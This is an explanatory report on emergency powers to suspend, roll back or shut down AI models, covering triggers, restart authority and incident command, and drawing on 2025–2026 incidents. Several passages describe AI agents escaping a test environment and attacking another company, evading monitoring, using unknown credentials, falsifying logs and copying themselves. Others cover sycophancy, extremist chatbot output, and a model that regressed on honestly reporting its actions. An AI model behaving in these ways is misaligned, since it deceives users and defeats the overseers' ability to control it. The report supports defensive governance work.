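# Temporary emergency powers in AI incidents and how they are revoked

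## What an emergency power over an AI model is

An emergency power over an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a standing authority to slow, restrict or switch off the model at once, without the approvals normally required, when waiting would do serious harm. A company can hold this power over its own products, and a government can hold it over a company. The holder may have to stop a model within minutes, but gathering the evidence to justify the stop, or to show that it can end, takes days or weeks.

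On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic began removing both models for all users, although the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a flaw, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in the coming weeks. It published the report on August 26, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

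In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) warns that catastrophic harm can unfold before courts and agencies have time to build a record. Hall writes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the people at the switch may have to decide without all the information. An emergency power is therefore permission to act on weak evidence, and designing one is mostly a matter of deciding what limits to attach.

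### What there is to stop, and who can stop it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Policy writers often include potential danger in the definition. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for handling models that prove dangerous after release, adopts a definition that requires good reason to believe the model could pose severe risks to public safety.

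A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Running the model is called inference. A server loads the weights, takes in a question or task, and computes a response. Weights in storage do nothing, so a developer can halt inference everywhere and still have the model intact. Withdrawing a model from use in this way, while keeping the ability to restore it, is called a suspension. Replacing the running version with an earlier one is called a rollback.

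Deployment means making a model available for use. The word also refers to the resulting system, which consists of the weights and the software around them, such as user accounts and filters that block certain requests. One set of weights can have several deployments. Perez explains that the two models Anthropic withdrew in June were the same underlying model. The public had a version with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had one with some safeguards lifted.

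The surrounding software matters even more in an agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. The model only produces output. A separate program acts on that output, for example by sending an email or making a payment, and it needs passwords and digital keys to do so. Anyone who can revoke these credentials can therefore stop the action, even if the model keeps producing output.

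Different parties control these pieces. The developer normally holds the weights and checkpoints. Cloud providers own many of the servers on which inference runs, and some also sell access to the model. When Anthropic's Fable 5 returned, Anthropic's own services were to come first, followed by access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. A business customer that builds a product on the model controls the product's accounts and permissions. A tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets such customers halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An individual user can do little more than end their own session. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji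 (2026) call whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner" and point out that this need not be the developer.

Stopping a model is easy when one company controls the servers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial". It gets hard once others have the weights. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which a firm licenses a model, retrains it and runs it on rented machines, under a contract that gives the developer no operational control. They add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

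Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot get the copies back, so an order to the developer can stop only the copies it can reach. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks of open-weight models spread irreversibly after release, and their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their plan because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

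### The five parts of an emergency power

A complete emergency power, whether in a company handbook or a statute, has five parts. The trigger is the event or finding required before anyone may use the power. The holder is the person or body who may then use it. The permitted measures are the actions the holder may take. The duration is how long an order made under the power stays in force if nobody takes further action. The way of ending is how the order can end sooner, including who decides and on what evidence.

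In an invented case, a developer called Larkfield sells a model that businesses use to process invoices. At 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, Larkfield's monitoring shows agents at eleven customers changing the bank details on invoices without being asked. This meets the trigger in Larkfield's emergency rule, which is the same unauthorised financial action at three or more customers within an hour. The holder of the emergency power is the incident commander, the one person who directs the response to an incident and can hand that role over. She may take tools away from the model, suspend it or roll it back, but she may not delete its weights. At 2:25 she cuts the model off from every customer's payment systems without knowing the cause, which the rule allows.

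Her order lasts 72 hours and expires at 2:25 on Friday. By Thursday evening the engineers have traced the fault to a weekend update but have not finished testing the repair. The commander cannot extend her own order. Larkfield's head of safety holds restart authority, the right to approve the return of a stopped model. He reads the findings and renews the order for another 72 hours. On Saturday the repair passes its tests. He gives ten customers their payment tools back, watches for a day, and lifts the rest of the order on Sunday night.

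Without a trigger in the rule, the commander would have spent the early hours arguing about whether the situation was serious enough to use the power. The rule also set a duration, so someone had to look at the findings when it ended on Thursday evening.

Real proposals tend to specify how a stop begins in more detail than how it ends. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a shutdown power over large AI companies. The Secretary could use it after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The measures include stopping inference and shutting the model down. The bill sets no duration for an order or for the power itself, so an order continues unless the Secretary or a court acts. A company has 48 hours to petition the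 Secretary and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The petition does not pause the order, and it counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

In a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it also remains unclear who can trigger a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

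### An order and the power behind it

An emergency power is the authority to issue emergency orders, and an order is one use of that power against a named model, system or company. Larkfield's order ended when its head of safety lifted the last restriction, but the rule that had let the commander act was still in force, and she could have used it again on Monday. The power needs to be ended separately. There are four ways an order or a power can end.

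| Ending | How it comes about | What ends | What it shows about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | The holder, or whoever has restart authority, decides | An order, in whole or in part | Usually that someone judged the order no longer necessary |
| Expiry | A set date passes and nobody renews | An order or a power | Nothing |
| Repeal | The body that created the power withdraws it | The power; orders already in force may survive, depending on the wording | Nothing about any particular model |
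| Annulment | A court finds an order, or the power itself, unlawful | Whatever the court strikes down | Usually nothing, since the court rules on legality |

Of the ways an emergency order can end, only lifting normally involves a judgment about the model, and even then the holder of the power may lift the order for reasons of cost or politics. A dangerous model may return to use because a court annuls a badly made order or because the order expires.

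According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government lifted its June order on June 30, 18 days after issuing it. The government kept its general authority over exports. A power meant to be temporary needs a limit in the grant itself. This idea is at least as old as the Roman dictatorship, whose holder served for no more than six months.

### Three kinds of incident

The appropriate trigger, measures and ending for an emergency power depend on what has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk, and classes both reliability problems and loss of control as malfunctions. For emergency powers, it helps to distinguish between misuse by people, faulty behaviour of a released product, and loss of control.

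In misuse, a person gets a working model to help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. A measure aimed at that person may be enough, such as the internet address filtering or access restrictions that Feldgoise and colleagues mention. Sometimes the developer has to restrict other users too. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, political operatives use agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country. The company caps the number of prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved, safety-critical customers. The cap stays on for the several months it takes to identify the culprits and put tighter controls in place.

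An AI product can behave faultily without anyone intending harm, as Larkfield's invoice agents did. Blocking individual users would have achieved nothing in that case. The developer has to change or withdraw the product, which it can usually do alone, and the decision to restart depends on a tested repair.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of loss of control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition and distinguish such incidents from misuse and ordinary failure, which "have owners who can be ordered to act". In a loss of control, the developer may be unable to comply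 with an order, or may be reading logs that the AI system has falsified. The order may have to go to a cloud company, data centre or network operator that has done nothing wrong.

Ending such an order is also harder. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they would face the same threat again. A hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

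How early an emergency power can be used depends on how loss of control is defined. Gruetzemacher uses a stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. A power with that trigger might become available too late to be of much use. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives bill is far broader. It includes any covered model that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could arguably include Larkfield's invoice agents. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

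Responders may also not know which kind of incident they face. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion without knowing its source, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. Until then it could have passed for an attack by human hackers. The holder of an emergency power must therefore be allowed to take the first measures before anybody has classified the incident. The classification can come later, when it is needed to decide how long the stop lasts and what would end it.

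### Stopping too late and never letting go

People often fail to stop something dangerous even when they can. Perez describes a man who was caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

That hazard was visible, and anyone could press the button. With a commercial AI model, the person who can shut it down also has money at stake. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, since a shutdown hurts a company's competitiveness and disrupts its operations. O'Brien and colleagues add reputational and legal risks. Perez used two language models to code a large set of recorded AI harms and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained. The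 set includes deepfakes and fraud, so it is only a loose guide to frontier models.

The opposite error is to keep a justified stop in place after the reason for it has passed. This can happen because whoever lifts the stop will take the blame if something goes wrong, while leaving it in place mostly hurts customers who have no say.

An emergency power can leave a dangerous model in use or keep a safe one out of use, and guarding against one error can make the other more likely. A low threshold for stopping a model leads to faster stops, but more of them will be based on false alarms, and someone must be willing to end each one. Requiring proof of safety before restart keeps dangerous models out of use, but it can also keep safe ones out indefinitely, because a search for hidden faults has no natural end. It may also delay the next stop, because an incident commander who knows that a stop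 is very hard to undo will wait for better evidence before ordering one. If stops expire automatically after a short time, a model may return to use with the fault still in it.

The two aims do not always conflict. A commander whose order will lapse or face review within three days risks less by giving it early. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise much larger shutdowns, of networks and power supplies, if they expect the harm from the shutdown to be manageable. A short time limit may therefore lead to earlier stops as well as briefer ones. It does not settle what should happen if the time runs out before the cause is known. Letting the model return may be tolerable if the problem is a faulty invoice tool, but if an agent may have copied itself elsewhere, the decision should pass at the deadline to someone other than the original holder of the power, and the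 stop should stay in place until that person decides.

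## Choosing the measure: slow, restrict, roll back, shut down or cut the power

An incident commander who has decided to act can slow a model, remove one of its functions, return it to an earlier version or switch it off. If the developer cannot or will not act, somebody else may have to shut down the data center, disconnect it from the network or cut its power. Harsher measures stop more kinds of harm, but they also hurt more people who depend on the model. The harshest also take longer, because they need the cooperation of outsiders or a court order.

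*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, lists graduated responses to a dangerous model, drawing heavily on safety controls that Shevlane and colleagues had described earlier that year. The responses range from restricting particular users and limiting how often people can use the model, through removing capabilities and banning certain uses, to shutting the model down. O'Brien and colleagues wanted small measures to be available because a company that can only switch off the whole model will hesitate. They worried that companies would be less willing to pull a model that runs inside many other products. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

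*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same research group, includes the list alongside thresholds for using each measure and continuous logging of what the model does. Graduated measures have since been proposed in Congress in the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the broadcaster DW, a company would disable or throttle technical processes under the act, and there would be no physical switch.

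### Slowing and restricting

Throttling means capping how much a model does in a given time. The cap can limit the prompts it accepts, its calls to other software, or the number of people or applications that use it. A developer can usually set a cap in its own systems within minutes and remove it just as fast. Many customers will notice only a slower service, but long automated tasks may stall. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the destabilised country, agents had been nearly useless under an earlier cap because they ran out of prompts a few minutes into each hour. When the company raised the cap, they became practical for both honest startups and political operatives. Throttling is therefore useful against harms that need volume, such as disinformation, but does little when a single answer is dangerous, such as the design of a pathogen.

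Suspending accounts is more precise, because the developer, or a business customer that runs its own product on the model, blocks only the people responsible. This also takes minutes, and a wrongly blocked user can have the account back the same day. The measure fails when nobody knows who is responsible. Developers can identify their paying customers fairly easily, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may know much less about people who reach the model through another company's product. A developer can then cut off everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, if it drew up the list beforehand. Neither approach helps if the model itself is at fault.

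The developer can disable one capability by blocking certain outputs or removing a tool, such as web browsing or access to payment systems. Larkfield's commander did this with her first order. For agents, the quickest way is often to revoke their credentials, which is how the MuleSoft product works, according to Axios. Customers who rely on the disabled function lose it, while other customers can keep working.

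How long it takes to remove a capability depends on where it comes from. The software around a model is easy to change and to change back, but an ability stored in the weights is much harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues note that training a model on human ratings, a common method, steers it away from dangerous outputs without deleting its ability to produce them.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people but left the rest of Gemini running. The feature was only three weeks old when critics noticed that it was misrepresenting the race of historical figures. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported the pause on February 22. A day later, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature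 to show a range of people but had failed to exempt requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Google could technically have switched the feature back on at any time, but Raghavan promised extensive testing first, and the feature was so new that there was presumably no trusted earlier version to restore. It returned on August 28, 2024, six months after the pause, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Paying English-language users were to get it first. Google told Quartz that it had improved its evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. The feature now ran on a newer image model, Imagen 3, and did less than before. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* lists children and photorealistic,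 identifiable individuals among the subjects Google had ruled out. A restriction that takes minutes to impose can thus last for months if the developer has to rebuild what it switched off.

### Rerouting and rollback

Rerouting sends a request to a different model, usually an older or weaker one. The software that receives each request already decides which model will answer it, so the developer only has to change the rule. Companies do this routinely. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a router that in 2025 sent messages showing acute distress to models that reason before answering, and a smaller model that in 2026 took over when paying users reached their usage limit. In 2026, Anthropic rerouted requests from Fable 5 to another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8. Users still get an answer, but it may be worse, and a product that a customer has tuned to one model may not work properly on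 another. Rerouting fails if the software does not detect a dangerous request, or if the substitute model has the same weakness.

A developer can roll back a model only if it has kept the earlier version, along with its prompts, filters and tool connections, and has enough servers to run it. Developers regularly retire old models, and may retire one for some users while keeping it ready for others. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it available through the API, which other companies' software uses.

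Engineers then load the old weights onto servers and move the traffic across, preferably in portions, while they watch for errors. They also have to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, because they will have written the current prompt for the newer version and the old version may follow it badly. If the update taught the model to use a new tool, such as a payment service, the old version may call it wrongly or not at all.

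Changing the default model does not move every user. Many business customers pin their product to a fixed version to avoid unexpected changes in its behaviour. Customers who pinned the earlier version never encountered the fault, but those who pinned the faulty one will stay on it unless the developer withdraws it or persuades them to switch. Individual users' choices can also persist. When OpenAI introduced new models in September 2026, its Codex desktop app kept any model a user had selected by hand, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. In October, free users, most paying users and subscribers using the most powerful reasoning option each got a different GPT-6 model in the chat tab. A commander at such a company has to find out which services run the faulty version before she can declare a rollback complete.

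The older version also has faults. The update may have closed a security hole, which a rollback would reopen while people are looking for weaknesses. The older version may even contain the fault that caused the incident. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for pulling previous versions from the market too when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem. Before a rollback, engineers should check the older version with the test that exposes the fault, which may take an hour and could prevent a second incident.

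### The GPT-4o rollback and later cases

The best documented rollback is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. It made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two post-mortems.

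The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It does not name the person who made that decision.

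OpenAI monitored use of the new version of ChatGPT over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users were back on the earlier version while paid subscribers were still waiting, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). This order of steps is worth copying because OpenAI could change the prompt at once, which gave partial protection while the full rollback was under way.

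OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Within weeks, on June 6, 2025, it announced another rollback, withdrawing an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. This time the warning came from a measurement, so OpenAI did not have to weigh an expert's unease against a good test score.

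Rolling back the model could not have fixed the incident at Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025. Its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought outdated instructions back into use. These included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering. The fault was in these instructions and the code that delivered them, so older weights would have received the same instructions.

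xAI noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot 16 hours after the update, or at about 3 p.m. Grok must therefore have gone on posting for at least three hours after the company knew. The stop was a partial suspension. xAI froze the public account, but people could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Engineers ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible, then removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

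Restoring a prompt can be much faster when somebody has already found the bad line. In February 2025, Grok users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it only because xAI made its prompts public. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said the company reverted the change immediately (Fortune, 2025).

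In 2026, OpenAI reversed one change after it had reached users and held back a new model before anyone outside the company could depend on it. On February 4, it restored the time that GPT-5.2 spends thinking at one of its settings, which it had lowered by mistake on January 10. The mistake affected quality and posed no known danger to anyone, but correcting that single setting took 25 days. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The new version had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead, according to Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026). OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra in service, and no customer had to rebuild a product.

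### Suspension and shutdown

If no earlier version is known to be safe, the developer can suspend the model. To do so, it blocks all requests on its own services, which it can do within minutes, and asks the cloud companies that also sell access to do the same. The weights stay in storage, so restoring the model is technically simple, and the developer can widen access in stages. Meanwhile, every product built on the model stops working unless its owner has arranged a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could lead to deaths in some industries. They want developers to agree with customers in advance on fallbacks, such as a less capable system or a human operator, and to contact safety-critical customers first.

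A hypothetical case shows why a company might suspend a model for all users. Somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to defeat the filters on another company's model, which starts giving out dangerous biological information. The second company blocks the users it catches but cannot repair the filters fast enough. It considers limiting access to approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. It then suspends the model for everyone, uses the leaked model to strengthen its defences, tests the result and restores the service. An outside body may certify the tests.

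A suspension may leave copies of the model running inside the company, for example in research or in long tasks that agents have already begun. A shutdown stops these too, and the developer needs one when the model's own behaviour is the danger. It requires a complete list of where the model runs because, as Axios points out, strong AI systems run across many machines and can't be switched off at a single point. The shutdown fails if copies run on machines the developer does not control. Stopping agents abruptly may also leave payments half made or files half moved, which engineers will have to sort out before a restart.

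O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic shutdown triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and manual ones for cases that need careful thought. OpenAI's current rule for its own agents falls between the two. According to Axios, responders must pause the suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

*Deployment Corrections* also lists decommissioning, which means deleting the model or destroying the equipment that holds it. This cannot be undone, and it may destroy evidence that engineers need to find the cause of the incident. A commander gains little from it in the first hours, since weights in storage do nothing. It makes more sense later, after an investigation has shown that the model cannot be made safe.

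### When the developer cannot stop the model

The measures so far depend on a developer or customer who controls the model and is willing to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan and colleagues, October 2026) covers what US authorities could do about a loss of control if those measures fail. It arranges the responses as a ladder with six rungs.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
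|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
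| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Officials must reach many private parties, and one missed path is a problem |
| 6 | Disconnect from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

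The first two measures already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents in testing may be able to get around monitoring, and cases in which agents acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios.

Shutting down a facility depends on the data centre's operator. A willing operator who knows which machines to stop can do so quickly and restart them later, but one who cannot tell the machines apart must also cut off other companies that rent space in the building. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time. Suddenly disconnecting a large site from the grid can also affect the power supply far away. When one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million customers,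 the power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, according to 404 Media.

Cutting the network connection leaves the machines running, which preserves evidence and makes the measure fairly easy to reverse. If the cut covers the whole site, though, it also takes every other tenant offline. If the operator refuses to disconnect, officials have to compel each company that carries its traffic, and Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers for this ill-suited, untested or both.

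Colgan and colleagues conclude that, under current US law, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough to stop it. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the rules for the grid make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. They also weren't written for a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

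Even with better law, officials would have to find the machines and then deal with backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events when the sites lost their grid connection. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their own generators to free grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some future sites may have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site that Amazon is developing in West Texas and another of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing nearby with Chevron.

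Colgan and colleagues accept that officials facing a threat to civilisation would cut the power first and worry about the law afterwards. Their concern is a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that officials can identify. In their example, a company's cyber agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. The agent would need to be stopped fast, but the threat would probably not be serious enough for a utility to ignore its legal duties. Even in this case, Colgan and colleagues consider cutting grid power a weak backstop and expect that officials would realistically have to go through the courts if private firms did not act voluntarily. A government could therefore gain more from arranging fast cooperation with data centre operators than from a new legal power over utilities.

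Their analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. Some agents seem able to move to almost any device, they write, and cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed putting the switch in AI chips, which would run only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios. Withdrawing the authorisation would stop a chip wherever its electricity came from. But engineers would have to harden today's versions against tampering, and countries with access to the chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them.

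### Matching the measure to the incident

The least drastic measure is the best choice only if it is likely to work, and in the first hour the commander may not know enough to judge. If the possible harm is serious and she does not know the cause, a broad measure that she can easily undo is safer than a narrow one that may miss the fault. She can suspend the model, then restore functions as the engineers rule them out as the cause. She can also combine measures, as OpenAI did with the prompt change and the rollback. The table assumes that she has at least a rough idea of what is wrong.

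| Kind of incident | Least drastic measure likely to work | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| A few known users misuse a sound model | Suspend their accounts | They come back under other names |
| Unknown users misuse it on a large scale | Throttle everyone except approved customers | A single answer could do serious harm |
| One function produces harmful results | Disable that function | The same fault appears elsewhere |
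| Agents take unauthorised actions in customers' systems | Revoke their credentials and tools | Nobody has a full list of their credentials |
| An update makes the model behave worse | Change the prompt at once, then roll back | The earlier version has the same fault |
| A faulty prompt or surrounding code causes the behaviour | Pause the affected service and restore the old prompt or code | Engineers cannot find the cause |
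| Filters against severe harms fail and the developer cannot repair them quickly | Reroute dangerous requests to a weaker model if the software can recognise them; otherwise suspend | Copies remain in use elsewhere |
| The model resists control on the developer's own machines | Shut down all running copies | Copies run on other companies' machines |
| A rogue agent runs at a known site outside the developer's control | Have the site's operator shut down the machines, under court order if necessary | The operator cannot or will not act in time; disconnect the network, then the power |
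| A rogue agent moves between unknown machines | No single measure; revoke known credentials and isolate each machine as responders find it | The agent spreads faster than responders can find it |

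## Who in a lab may stop a model and who may restart it

An incident commander can choose between these measures only if her colleagues already accept her right to choose. Fire services ran into this problem during the California wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies answered to different chiefs and struggled to work together. The agencies responded by developing the Incident Command System, which is now part of the National Incident Management System, the shared standard for US emergency services. Companies that run large computer services have since adapted the Incident Command System.

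### How incident command works

One person commands the response, assigns roles such as operations, planning and communication, and fills any role left unassigned. The commander also divides the response into operational periods, often of 12 or 24 hours, and sets written objectives for each. As an incident grows, responders should record their objectives, tactics and assignments in an Incident Action Plan, according to *Transfer of Command (Continued)*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency.

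When command passes to someone else, the outgoing commander must brief her successor, face to face if possible, and the responders must announce and record the change. FEMA's reasons for a transfer include the arrival of a more qualified person, a legal requirement and the end of a shift. The last transfer happens when the response is over and responsibility goes to the home agency. Around the same time, the commander releases people and equipment according to a plan, a step called demobilisation. Her special authority therefore ends at a definite point, even if the damage will take years to repair.

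Google's *Managing Incidents* shows what happens without such a system. In its invented example, an engineer, Mary, is trying to fix a failing service while executives demand explanations. Her colleague Malcolm hears about the problem second-hand and makes a change without telling her, and the remaining servers fail. In a second version, Mary asks another engineer to take command so she can concentrate on the repair, and only the operations team may change the system. At the end of the day, the commander hands over by saying "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until her successor confirms.

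Google's engineers declare an incident early, since a minor one is easy to close. They declare one if a second team has to help, if customers can see the fault, or if an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. An hour is a reasonable wait for a failing web service, but it may be too long when an agent is breaking into other computers.

The standard American guidance for security teams is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61, revised April 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It only suggests that organisations consider naming a lead for each incident, but is firmer that a company's policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leaders may keep the decision over critical services for themselves.

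NIST also pays more attention to the end of an incident. Recovery used to take a day or two and now often takes weeks or months, which is longer than anybody can stay in command. Responders can set a time limit for each containment measure, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. Recovery staff should know in advance which authorisations they need for each step, and somebody declares the recovery over when it meets set criteria. This comes close to a separate restart authority, although NIST does not say who should hold it.

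### Assigning the roles in an AI lab

When a serious alert arrives, the lab's monitoring system should page one person each from security, safety research and the team that runs the affected model. Whoever answers first takes command and hands over if somebody better suited joins. This may put a junior engineer in charge of a research director during the incident. Google accepts this. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, explains that incident roles there depend on knowledge and context rather than reporting chains.

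The following arrangement would suit a large lab. The time limits are illustrative.

| What is running | Who may stop it | When the order comes up for review | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal evaluation | Anyone paged, or the researcher running it | After 24 hours | The safety lead on duty |
| A training run | Anyone paged | After 24 hours | The head of safety, with the agreement of security |
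| One tool or function of a public model | Anyone paged | After 72 hours | The head of safety |
| A whole public model | The incident commander | After 72 hours | The head of safety and one senior leader who does not answer for the product's revenue |

A lab's leaders should not reserve the decision in the last row for themselves, although NIST's guidance would allow it, because a commander who has to wake the chief executive before suspending a model may lose an hour. She can inform the leaders as she acts.

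One person other than the commander should speak to the government, because the commander has too much else to do. NIST recommends that designated people notify regulators and the police, following criteria in the response plan and with management's approval. A lab can give that approval in advance for severe incidents. The contact tells officials what the lab has stopped and what it knows so far, but should not promise a date for the model's return, because someone else decides that.

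Another person keeps the log, which should record each action, who ordered it, when, and on what evidence. The Google Docs team writes its incident notes in a different product, because notes kept in Docs would be unavailable during an outage. An AI lab has a further reason to keep its log on separate systems, because an agent with access to the log could alter it. For the same reason, responders should not ask the suspect model to summarise the evidence.

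Google's planning lead also tracks every change from the system's normal state so that engineers can reverse it later. In a lab, this record would list blocked tools, altered prompts, revoked credentials and emergency permissions that responders gave one another. Without it, some restrictions will probably stay in place because everybody has forgotten them. Forgetting emergency permissions is worse, because an attacker or an agent could use them.

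The commander's authority lapses when she hands over, when her order reaches its deadline, or when the incident closes, whichever comes first. The stop can remain in force after that, and the holder of restart authority then decides when to end it.

### Why many people may stop a model and few may restart it

Suppose that a model is dangerous and that ten employees each have a 50% chance of noticing. If any one of them may stop it, the chance that somebody does is 99.9%. Suppose instead that the model is off but still dangerous, and that each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any one of them may restart it, the chance that somebody does is 65%. If only one of them may restart it, the chance is 10%.

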